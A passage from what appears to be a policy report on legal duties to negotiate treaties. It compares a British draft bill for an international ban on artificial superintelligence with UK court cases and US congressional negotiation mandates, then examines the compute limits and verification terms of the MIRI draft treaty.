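In 2009, the Court of Appeal considered a duty to try in a case about fuel poverty. A household was in fuel poverty if it needed to spend more than a tenth of its income on energy to keep adequately warm. An act of 2000, which also began as a private member's bill, required ministers to publish and carry out a strategy to end fuel poverty "as far as reasonably practicable". The strategy aimed to end it in vulnerable households by 2010. Energy prices then rose, and it became clear that the government would miss the target.

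Friends of the Earth and Help the Aged argued that ministers had to do whatever was needed to meet the target. They lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. The judges held that the government had to try to meet the target, but did not have to guarantee success and could take its budget into account.

A Home Secretary could use the same reasoning to defend a modest diplomatic effort, by pointing to the department's few negotiators and other urgent work. The defence would be weaker than in 2009 because clause 32 lacks the words "as far as reasonably practicable" and because talks cost far less than insulating millions of homes.

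Duties to report have worked better in court. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to prepare policies that will keep emissions within legal limits, and to report on them to Parliament. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy did not meet these requirements. The minister had approved it without being told how much each policy would cut emissions. The policies that officials could quantify added up to only about 95% of the cuts needed for 2033–37, and the report to Parliament did not mention the gap.

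The judge ordered the government to produce a new report by the end of March 2023, but did not choose any climate policies himself. The government met the deadline, but in May 2024 another judge found the new plan unlawful too, partly because the minister had wrongly assumed that every policy would succeed in full. The government published a third plan in October 2025. Each ruling forced ministers to explain their plans more fully, though none directly cut emissions.

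Judges could compare the climate policies with a numerical limit, but clause 35 of the British draft would require only a summary of the steps taken towards an agreement. A Home Secretary who had done nothing could comply by reporting that. The report would be useful evidence in a claim under clause 32.

A duty to report is even easier to check when it has a deadline. Section 18 of the 2018 withdrawal act gave ministers until the end of 31 October 2018 to tell Parliament what they had done to seek a customs arrangement with the EU, so anyone could check the next morning whether they had made the statement. The British draft sets no deadline for its annual report. When an act sets no deadline, courts usually require ministers to act within a reasonable time, but lawyers could argue for months about what was reasonable.

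### Suing the Home Secretary

Anyone who asks for judicial review in England must have a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Judges have interpreted this generously for serious campaign groups, as in the Pergau case, so ControlAI could probably sue. An MP might also qualify. A British AI company would have an unusually direct interest, because the domestic ban would bind it but not its foreign competitors. Even a company that opposed the ban might want a court to make the minister seek the treaty.

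Claimants must sue promptly, and within three months of the breach at most. That deadline is easy to work out if the Home Secretary misses a fixed date. A failure to seek an agreement has no obvious starting point, though a claimant could argue that the breach continued for as long as the minister did nothing. A judge would probably dismiss as premature a claim brought a few months after the act came into force.

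The claim could be useful even if it failed, because the Home Secretary would have to explain the state of the talks to someone outside government. Government departments have a duty of candour in judicial review, which means they must give the court an honest account of what they did and why. If disclosure would damage national security, the court could examine some of the evidence in a closed hearing, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the claimant's interests. A judge might therefore see material from the restricted annex.

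The Home Secretary could also rely on the rule that English courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. The minister could argue that the US and China would have refused a ban however hard Britain tried. Judges can set this rule aside for reasons of exceptional public interest, and a claimant could reply that the act requires an attempt, whatever its chances of success.

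| Duty in the British draft | Clearest breach | Likely order if the claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial meetings (clause 33) | Half a year passes and the minister calls none | A declaration of breach, perhaps with a date for the next meeting |
| Emergency plans (clause 34) | Six months pass and the minister has no plans | An order to prepare them |
| Annual report (clause 35) | The report is very late or omits something the clause requires | An order to lay the report or redo it |
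| Negotiating objectives (clause 35) | The first report contains none | An order to publish them, leaving their content to the minister |
| Seeking an agreement (clause 32) | The minister takes no steps, or pursues only a different kind of agreement | A declaration of breach, perhaps with an order to reconsider |

A court could enforce even the fixed duties only in part. It could order the Home Secretary to call a meeting but could not make foreign ministers attend. It could also require the minister to set negotiating objectives, though it would not say which concessions to offer.

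Under clause 32, judges might find it easier to decide whether the minister was seeking the right treaty than whether the minister was trying hard enough. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. The compact would keep AI under human control, make developers open about risks and let independent experts check their work, but it would not ban ASI. If the government were seeking no other agreement, a judge could read the compact and conclude that its principal purpose was not the one in clause 32. The government's best answer would be that the compact was a step towards a ban, and the government would need evidence that someone had planned the next step.

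If the Home Secretary lost, the judge would probably just declare that the minister had broken the law, because ministers nearly always comply with such rulings. Courts can also order a minister to act, and find the minister in contempt for disobeying. In 1993 the House of Lords upheld a finding of contempt against the Home Secretary's office because Kenneth Baker had disobeyed an order to bring an asylum seeker back to Britain. But that order required one definite act, and a judge would be very reluctant to threaten contempt over an instruction as indefinite as negotiating harder.

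### Do negotiators lose their freedom?

When the government abolished the child refugee duty, it argued that Parliament should leave negotiations to ministers. According to Drax's website, the "Government's hands should not be bound by Parliament in negotiations". Andrew Bowie, another Conservative MP, also relayed the argument that negotiating objectives do not belong in an act of Parliament. Ministers need to be able to change their aims when circumstances change, and a legal duty also affects a government's bargaining strength.

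This is a fair objection to the Benn Act, which dictated what Johnson had to request, when, and which answer he had to accept. It is much weaker against section 17, which set the aim and left the tactics to ministers. They could choose when to raise the subject, what text to propose and what to offer in return. The government undermined its own argument by promising to pursue an agreement "no less than" the one section 17 described, because if it meant to keep that promise, the duty restricted it very little.

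The objection is stronger when a minister wants to give up seeking a ban in exchange for something else, such as American cooperation on safety tests. Supporters of the British bill would say the duty is meant to prevent such a trade. A minister who thought the tests were worth more than a hopeless campaign for a ban could reasonably see the duty as a serious constraint.

Lawsuits could also affect the choice of tactics, which clause 32 leaves open. A minister who expected to defend the government's record in court might prefer formal meetings and published proposals to private conversations, even when private conversations were more likely to work. Closed hearings would reduce that risk, but cautious officials would probably still want a paper trail.

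### Repeal

Whatever a court ordered, a government with a majority could ask Parliament to change the law. The *European Union (Withdrawal Agreement) Act 2020* repealed the Benn Act, whose requirements had already been met, and the next section of the 2020 Act removed the duty on child refugees. Parliament could repeal the British draft's requirements for meetings and reports as easily as clause 32, although ministers would have less reason to ask. In 2020 the government presented its new duty to make a statement as going "above and beyond" the duty it was abolishing.

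Repeal at least forces a government to act in public. Ministers had to defend the change in both Houses and overturn a defeat in the Lords. The Home Office published a factsheet denying that the government was turning its back on vulnerable refugees. If the commitment to negotiate had been only a policy, ministers could have dropped it quietly.

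## Acts of Congress that told presidents to negotiate

Campaigners could take a British Home Secretary to court for ignoring clause 32, but an American President under a similar duty could reply that Congress has no power to order negotiations. Congress has still ordered them, on subjects from sea turtles to nuclear fuel. The results depended less on how firmly Congress worded the orders than on the provisions it attached to them.

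### Who controls negotiation?

The US Constitution gives the President the power to make treaties, but it does not specify who decides whether to begin talks. Congress controls federal spending, regulates trade with other countries and makes the criminal law, so it could ban ASI at home, stop exports of AI chips and refuse to fund government AI projects. The dispute is whether Congress can also tell the President to open talks with a foreign government.

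Presidents usually cite a 1936 Supreme Court case, United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp., to argue that Congress cannot direct negotiations. Congress had authorised Franklin Roosevelt to stop arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to sell 15 machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given the President too much of its power. The Court disagreed, and Justice George Sutherland added that the Senate could not intrude into negotiation and that "Congress itself is powerless to invade it". Lawyers have quoted that remark ever since, although he did not need it to decide the case, because Roosevelt had acted with Congress's approval.

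The Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2015, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*. A 2002 Act of Congress let Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace in their passports. Presidents Bush and Obama refused to apply it, because the United States did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court sided with the executive by six to three, holding that only the President can recognise foreign states. It also remarked, citing the machine-gun case, that the President has the sole power to negotiate treaties. But it declined to accept that the President controls foreign affairs as a whole, and stressed that Congress's ordinary checks still apply.

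Lawyers also disagree about whether Congress can use its spending power to steer diplomacy. In April 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending anything on bilateral dealings with China. The office's director met Chinese officials the next month. The Justice Department had advised that Congress could not use its spending power to stop the President's chosen diplomats from talking to a foreign government. Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings, but no court settled the matter.

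Supporters of Congress can argue that deciding whether the country should negotiate is separate from conducting the negotiation. On this view, Congress may set the aim by law, as it does in trade policy, while the President chooses the negotiators, the offers and the concessions. The President's lawyers can answer that opening talks is itself a diplomatic move, since an offer to negotiate may, for example, look like weakness. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a law that simply orders the President to seek a treaty, so the best guide is a lower court's decision in a case about turtles.

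### Sea turtles and shrimp

Shrimp trawlers catch sea turtles in their nets, and the turtles drown. In 1987 the US government required American shrimpers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape. Congress wanted foreign fleets to use similar methods, partly to protect turtles and partly because American shrimpers resented competitors who did not have to pay for the equipment. In section 609 of a November 1989 spending law, Congress both ordered negotiations and banned imports.

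Subsection (a) ordered the Secretary of State to "initiate negotiations as soon as possible" with every government whose fishing fleets might harm the turtles. The Secretary also had to seek changes to existing treaties and report the results to Congress within a year. Starting in May 1991, subsection (b) banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment harmful to the turtles. The President could exempt a country by certifying each year that it protected turtles about as well as the United States did, or that its waters posed no threat to them.

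Subsection (a) set out a clearer duty to seek a treaty than clause 32 of the British draft. It required the Secretary of State to start negotiations promptly and identified the governments he had to approach. Earth Island Institute, a conservation group, sued because it believed officials had neither started the negotiations nor applied the import ban properly.

The leading American judgment on an order of this kind is *Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* (1993), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two of the three judges who heard the case held that subsection (a) violated the separation of powers. They relied on Sutherland's remark and concluded that no federal court could hear the claim. The Supreme Court had earlier interpreted a law requiring the Commerce Secretary to report countries that undermined fishing agreements, but the Ninth Circuit thought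 that case was different because the law did not direct the President's diplomacy.

The majority described subsection (a) as an order to "negotiate and enter into treaties", but the text only required the Secretary of State to initiate negotiations and left him free to sign nothing. This weakens the majority's reasoning, because an order to start talks intrudes less on the President's power than an order to enter into treaties. The third judge, Melvin Brunetti, did not join the constitutional ruling. He thought both claims belonged in the Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court in New York.

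The judgment binds only the federal courts in the western states, but judges elsewhere have used it. Go Syfert's *Earth Island Inst. v. Christopher*, a list of later citations, includes *Kucinich v. Bush*, in which members of Congress failed to stop President George W. Bush from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The government relied on the judgment in 2017, when conservationists challenged plans for an American base on Okinawa, but the Ninth Circuit let their case go ahead. A law that requires officials to consider the effects of their own actions abroad therefore has a better chance in court than one that tells them to negotiate.

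Earth Island had much more success with the ban on shrimp imports than with the duty to negotiate, which judges would not order the Secretary of State to carry out. The government had applied the ban only to countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic. In 1995 the U.S. Court of International Trade concluded that it had to apply worldwide, including to shrimp from Asia, and gave the Secretary of State and other officials five months to comply. They asked for another year, but the court refused, as it recounted in *Earth Island Institute v. Daley*.

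An appeals court later weakened the ban by holding that it applied to shipments of shrimp rather than to whole nations, according to WILDLEX's *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans*. A boat that used excluder devices could sell to the United States even if its government had no programme to protect turtles, which gave that government less reason to adopt one.

India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand meanwhile challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country may restrict trade to conserve turtles but found that the United States had discriminated unfairly. American officials had negotiated a turtle convention with governments in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate one with the four complainants. In ruling against the United States, the Appellate Body cited subsection (a), the order that American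 judges had refused to enforce, as evidence that Congress itself had wanted such talks.

The United States kept the ban, applied it less strictly, and offered talks to governments around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia argued that only a concluded agreement would be enough. The Appellate Body rejected this in October 2001, because it would have let any one government veto the American measure by refusing to sign. It held that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate were enough if they were comparable to those the United States had made in the Americas. The Permanent Court had taken much the same view of a duty to negotiate in the 1931 railway case.

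Two agreements resulted. Governments in the Americas completed the Inter-American Convention for the Protection and Conservation of Sea Turtles in 1996, and it entered into force in 2001. Countries around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia settled in 2000 for a memorandum that is not legally binding. The convention still limits what the United States can do. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2025), which advises on American fisheries, asked officials to explore changing the convention so that Pacific islanders could catch some green turtles for cultural purposes.

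The Latin American governments that negotiated the convention included those whose shrimp the United States had first threatened to exclude, and the Indian Ocean talks got serious American attention only after the WTO ruling. In both cases the import ban seems to have done more to bring about talks than the order to negotiate. The order was still of some use because it gave the WTO a standard, written by Congress, for judging what American diplomats had done.

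### The nuclear fuel authority that never opened

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Congress responded with the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which President Carter signed that March. The act contains a series of orders to negotiate, and Carter, unlike some later presidents, broadly agreed with them.

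Its drafters worded some provisions more strongly than others. Section 403 told the President to take "immediate and vigorous steps to seek agreement from all nations" on common rules for nuclear exports. Under those rules, countries would sell only to buyers that accepted safeguards, the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Countries would also enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel only in plants under international supervision, because both processes can produce material for bombs.

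Section 104 required less of the President on an international nuclear fuel authority, which would have guaranteed fuel to countries that did without such plants. He had to begin "prompt discussions" on fuel supply, but the act only "authorized and urged" him to seek to negotiate the authority's creation. Congress may have been avoiding the constitutional dispute, or may have been less sure that it wanted the authority.

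| Section and subject | The President's or country's duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 104, international fuel authority | "institute prompt discussions" | Never created. The IAEA opened a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan in 2017 and filled it in 2019 |
| 105, review of the fuel cycle | "take immediate initiatives to invite" other countries | A review that Carter had already launched in 1977 finished in 1980 |
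| 203, sanctions and procedures after violations or thefts | "seek to negotiate" | No agreed schedule of sanctions. A convention on protecting nuclear material opened for signature in 1980 |
| 403, common export rules | "immediate and vigorous steps to seek agreement" | The main suppliers required full safeguards from 1992. They never agreed to put all enrichment and reprocessing under international supervision |
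| 404, existing supply agreements | "initiate a program immediately to renegotiate" | New agreements with Australia in force in 1981, Japan in 1988 and the European Community's nuclear body, Euratom, in 1996 |

Congress asked GAO, its auditing agency, to review the act after three years. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found that the executive branch had tried extensively to renegotiate the supply agreements, concentrating on countries likely to accept the new terms. Most of the work was unfinished, and the effort had strained relations with some customers. No common export policy had gained full acceptance. Other governments saw the United States as a "lukewarm" participant in talks on guaranteed fuel supplies, even though section 104 required those talks.

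GAO thought it was too early to judge, and the table partly supports that. But the delays were so long that it is hard to credit the orders with the results. The suppliers adopted full safeguards 14 years after the act, when inspectors had just uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme and West Germany and France had changed their own export policies. American diplomats had pressed for the rule throughout, and it helped that the United States already applied it to its own exports. But section 403 had not changed in the meantime, so it cannot explain why the suppliers agreed when they did.

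The act put some pressure on foreign governments. New supply agreements had to contain nine conditions, including safeguards on all peaceful nuclear work by customers without nuclear weapons, and export licences depended on similar tests. The pressure was limited because the President could waive many of the conditions and customers could buy elsewhere. GAO reported that other countries had sold sensitive nuclear technology over American objections. The European allies had an exemption, which presidents renewed every year until the allies signed a new agreement in 1995. A condition on exports of AI chips would have the same limits if buyers could find another supplier or if the President could keep renewing exemptions.

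The 1978 act did better on reporting. Section 601 required the President to report to Congress every January on the progress of each negotiation, with "an explanation of the precise reasons why progress has not been made" on any point. The report also had to assess whether any of the act's policies had made proliferation worse. The British draft requires neither these explanations nor an independent review like GAO's. Congress learned from GAO's review that foreign governments doubted the enthusiasm of US diplomats.

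The auditors found no effect from one part of the act, which said that the United States "shall endeavor to cooperate" with other countries on alternatives to nuclear power. Three years later, Congress had provided no money specifically for this, and no agency had used the provision to justify a programme. Section 104, which orders discussions on a fuel authority, is still in the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal laws. Any President since Carter could have breached it with hardly anybody noticing.

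### A certificate of good faith

In 1983, the Air Force was developing a missile that an F-15 fighter could fire at a satellite, and the Soviet Union already had an anti-satellite weapon. In that September's defence authorisation act, Congress barred spending on tests of the missile against objects in space until President Ronald Reagan certified that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate a ban on such weapons.

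In a letter to Congress, Reagan (1984) opposed a ban, arguing that nobody could reliably verify one and that the United States needed a way to threaten the Soviet satellites that tracked its forces. Until officials had found practical solutions, he wrote, "I do not believe it would be productive to engage in formal international negotiations". Having written this, he could not easily certify that he was trying to negotiate a ban.

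Congress then made the certificate easier to sign. Under the next year's act, it had to state only that the United States was seeking the "strictest possible limitations" on anti-satellite weapons consistent with its national security. The act also required a 15-day wait after certification and allowed no more than two tests that financial year, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 634*. American and Soviet negotiators started talks on nuclear and space weapons in Geneva in March 1985, which Reagan could cite as evidence that the United States was seeking limits.

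Reagan's officials did not see the condition as much of an obstacle. "There'll be a certification, and we'll proceed with the testing," one told the Los Angeles Times (*Pentagon Turns to Air Defenses*), months before Reagan signed anything. In May 1985 the Senate voted 74 to 9 to allow three more tests the following year on similar terms, and rejected a ban on testing by 51 to 35. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Backs Final Tests of Anti-Satellite Weapon* reported that Senator John Kerry wanted a ban as a signal of good faith, while Senator John Warner thought stopping the tests would be "a unilateral concession" that weakened the American position in Geneva.

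Reagan sent the certificate on 20 August 1985. In an accompanying statement, the White House (1985) said the United States was "endeavoring in good faith to negotiate" strict limits. It also said that a comprehensive ban was neither verifiable nor in the national interest, and that officials had not yet found any new agreement worth having but would keep studying the subject. On 13 September, an F-15 pilot destroyed an ageing American research satellite.

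It is doubtful that this counted as good faith by the standards of the International Court of Justice. The White House had ruled out the broadest agreement and could not identify a narrower one that it wanted. Its best defence was that the Soviet Union had no reason to bargain until the United States had a weapon to bargain with, and the statement did describe the tests as an incentive to the Soviets. But Reagan didn't have to persuade anyone of this, because Congress had left him to judge his own good faith.

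Three months after the test, Congress dropped the certificate requirement and cut off money for further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. While the pause held, the Air Force could still aim the missile at stars, which it did twice in 1986, but it could not show that the weapon worked reliably against satellites. The White House (1986) blamed many of the programme's problems on "Congress' own prohibition against testing". The Reagan administration cancelled the programme in 1988, and the United States did not destroy another satellite until 2008.

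Only the funding ban therefore changed what the Air Force did, since the good-faith condition affected just what Reagan had to sign. Neither produced a treaty on anti-satellite weapons, and governments still have not agreed on one. Congress can refuse on its own to fund a test, but it needs the President and a foreign government to get an agreement.

### Nuclear tests and a date to stop them

The 1992 law on nuclear testing combined a pause, a plan and a final date. Senator Mark Hatfield and his allies attached it to a bill that funded energy and water projects. Their amendment, section 507, opens by making federal money available for a nuclear test only if the section permits that test (Congressional Record, 3 August 1992). Congress therefore did not have to order anyone to stop testing.

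No tests could take place before July 1993. If the President wanted to resume after that, he had to send Congress a report that included a plan for achieving a multilateral test ban by 30 September 1996. He could then carry out up to 15 tests, mainly to make warheads safer. After 30 September 1996, testing had to stop "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*). President George H. W. Bush disliked the provision, but the bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he signed it in October 1992, a month before an election.

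President Clinton inherited the decision whether to resume nuclear testing or extend the pause in July 1993. Thomas Graham took part in the government's internal debate as a senior official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Graham (2021), in *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium*, recalls that in February 1993 every national security agency wanted to carry out the permitted tests, and nobody supported extending the pause. Some officials also wanted the eventual treaty to allow explosions of up to one kiloton. Clinton overruled the agencies and extended the pause in July 1993, and he kept it going even after China tested that October.

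The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the date in section 507. None of the other three laws came as close to achieving its goal on schedule, although the treaty has never entered into force. The date probably helped, because American weapons designers were going to lose their tests in 1996 anyway and so had less reason to resist a treaty that would also stop Russia and China. The pause also put pressure on Britain, which tested its weapons in Nevada and had to stop when the Americans did.

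Diplomats came to rely on the cut-off. When Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed loosening it in 1996, the Clinton administration warned of "a genuine risk of delaying or derailing" the treaty negotiations, according to the Congressional Record. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said the pause had contributed significantly to American efforts against proliferation.

The Soviet Union paused nuclear testing in October 1990 and France in April 1992 (Congressional Research Service, 2002), and those pauses helped persuade Congress to pass the 1992 law. China kept testing until July 1996, and France resumed for a few months in 1995. Moniz (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, therefore overstates the law's effect when he argues that it prompted other countries to stop testing. Clinton also wanted a test ban himself. Under a President as hostile to a test ban as Reagan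 was to a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the law might have produced 15 tests, a perfunctory plan and then a campaign for repeal.

India's nuclear tests in May 1998 ended the legal ban on U.S. testing, which was to last only until another state tested. The United States did not resume testing. By then it had signed the treaty and was paying its laboratories to maintain warheads without nuclear tests.

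### Commands and conditions compared

A plain command to negotiate can work if foreign governments want the talks. The fisheries law of 1976 included a provision, still in the U.S. Code, that the Secretary of State "shall renegotiate treaties" and "shall negotiate" new fishing agreements. The same law extended American control over fishing to 200 nautical miles from the coast and closed those waters to foreign fleets whose governments had no agreement. Both those governments and the State Department therefore had strong reasons to negotiate, and no judge had to decide whether the command was constitutional.

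Without that kind of interest, a reluctant President has little to fear from ignoring a command to negotiate. Courts following the turtle judgment would refuse to enforce it. Presidents of both parties have also declared, when signing bills, that they would treat orders about diplomacy as advisory. Congress can still demand reports, hold hearings and delay a President's nominees, but these methods work mostly by embarrassing the President.

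A condition gives the President something to lose, but its effect depends on who decides whether he has met it. Reagan could satisfy the 1983 and 1984 anti-satellite laws by signing a statement about his own intentions. Section 507 cut off testing on a fixed date unless a foreign state tested, which others could check with seismometers. Judges could compare the terms of the shrimp ban with the list of countries to which officials had applied it. A good-faith condition on AI funding would be as weak as the anti-satellite certificate unless someone other than the President had to confirm his good faith.

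Congress can also reward a President for negotiating. Since 1974 it has at times promised to vote quickly on trade agreements, by simple majority and without amendments, if they advance objectives it has set. The President remains free not to negotiate, so he has no order to call unconstitutional. Congress could make a similar offer for an agreement on ASI. This would help a President who already wanted to negotiate, since he might otherwise need 67 senators to approve the agreement, but it would not persuade an unwilling President to start.

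The international provision in Sanders and Casar's bill looks most like section 2 of the 1978 nuclear act, which declared it "the policy of the United States" to "actively pursue" better controls on nuclear trade. Judging by the sponsors' summary, the bill's provision is weaker than the turtle law's order to negotiate, has no condition attached, and lacks the annual report and independent review that came with the nuclear act. Such a provision avoids the constitutional objection because it commands nothing that a court could be asked to enforce.

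Other parts of the bill could do more to bring about a treaty. Its domestic ban resembles the halt to nuclear tests and could have a similar effect on American AI companies. If they could not build ASI, they would have a strong interest in a treaty that stopped their foreign rivals, and could lobby the President to seek one. They could also lobby Congress to repeal the ban, which would be easier. The bill's export controls could also serve as leverage, as the shrimp ban did, if the United States offered to relax them for governments that joined an agreement. The summary lists these controls only as another way to prevent ASI abroad and does not link them to negotiations.

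The sponsors should not copy the testing law's provision that its ban would lapse if another country tested. That was tolerable because a single nuclear test was not decisive. A ban on ASI that lapsed when another country built one would free American companies to build a second when it was most dangerous and least useful. An earlier trigger, such as proof that a rival had begun a prohibited training run, would leave time to respond but would also tempt companies to exaggerate what their rivals were doing.

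The way Congress passed these laws may matter as much as their wording. The turtle provision and the testing halt were parts of spending bills, and the anti-satellite condition was part of the annual defence bill, so presidents who disliked them had to accept them or veto money they wanted. Only the nuclear export law passed as a separate bill, and Carter supported it. Sanders and Casar have also introduced a separate bill, which President Trump can veto without losing funding he wants. Its treaty provision would have a better chance inside a defence bill, which Congress passes every year, and its supporters could also make some of that bill's funding conditional on it.

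## How a ban could be verified

A President or Home Secretary who opened talks on a ban would soon have to explain how governments could check each other's compliance. Nobody can safely test for ASI itself, so treaty drafters, like the drafters of the British bill, limit what developers seem to need to build it: specialised chips, large amounts of computing, and research into better methods.

The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI thinks companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and wants a halt that could last for decades.

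### The terms of the MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the only initial members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

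*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits as the MIRI draft but a council of 15, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Britain would therefore have a seat, whereas under the MIRI draft the United States and China would have to add it.

The limits on training use FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs:

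- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model.
- Anyone who plans to use more than 10²² FLOP must report the plan in advance, stick to approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Smaller training runs need no permission, and the technical body could allow larger ones for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. But because Chinese and American inspectors must both approve a medium-sized run, either country could block a harmless project in the other. In the book's variant, a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond or ask for more time within 30 days.

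Scher and colleagues deliberately set the main limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴.

Other proposals are more permissive. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, compare eight of them. They report that *A Narrow Path*, whose lead author is ControlAI's Andrea Miotti, would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and require licences above 10²⁵. The House version of the American bill sets the threshold for its pause at 10²⁵ FLOP.

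The MIRI draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build ASI, so inspectors would not have to prove that a system met the definition. This makes a breach much easier to establish, but a company could also break the treaty with a model no more dangerous than those already on sale.

The rules on chips apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, governments would have to find every such cluster, register it and place it under monitoring. Owners of large data centres could keep running them where they are. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.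 Koopmanschap and Barten found this requirement in none of the other seven proposals.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, let developers spread training over many small sites, or produce more efficient chips. Otherwise, developers could build better models while staying within the limits on computing. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

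A government with credible evidence of cheating could request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, known as a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own soil. This is the draft's weakest provision, because a secret project would be most dangerous in those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The book's variant requires only a majority to approve one.

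A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the government give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft lets any party sabotage, seize or attack the equipment as a last resort, even in a country that never joined, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. However, a treaty cannot take away the rights of states outside it, and lawyers dispute how far self-defence covers force used against an attack that has not begun. To leave the treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and surrender or disable its chip clusters first.

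### Why sixteen chips?

The limit on unmonitored clusters follows from the limit on training. The time a cluster needs to reach a given amount of computing is:

days = limit ÷ (chips × FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. If 16 chips reach 40% of that speed in practice, they perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day and would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume the chips reach 50% of their maximum speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. Either way, few people would try to break the main limit on a cluster that small.

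The lower limit on further training is less secure. The same 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore take a powerful model that has already been released and train it beyond what the treaty allows. To protect this limit as well as the main one, the treaty would have to cap unmonitored clusters at about a tenth of that size, or one or two chips.

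The table shows the formula's results for larger clusters, again at 40% utilisation. It also gives the date, taken from an appendix to the draft, by which governments are expected to have registered every cluster above each size.

| H100-class chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | Day 100 |
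| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |

These dates conflict with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days for all clusters. They are also too late for some clusters. A cluster of 9,000 chips could finish a banned run in just over three days, but the appendix gives governments ten days to register the cluster. In the paper, governments are expected to be watching clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the treaty starts, which would close most of this gap.

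### Four questions for inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four questions: whether the owner of the chips did the computing it declared, whether that computing obeyed the rules, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether anyone has a large undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so perfect checks on declared chips would achieve little if nobody was looking for hidden ones.

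One proposal combines six sources of evidence, or layers: security features inside AI chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and heat, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Several weak layers can add up to a strong check. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Real layers are only partly independent, because a government that controls a site can work against all of them at once.

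According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, also from 2025, includes a similar mix of inspectors, monitoring devices, satellites and whistleblowers. The main proposals therefore differ much more in where they set the limits than in how they would check them.

### Following the chips

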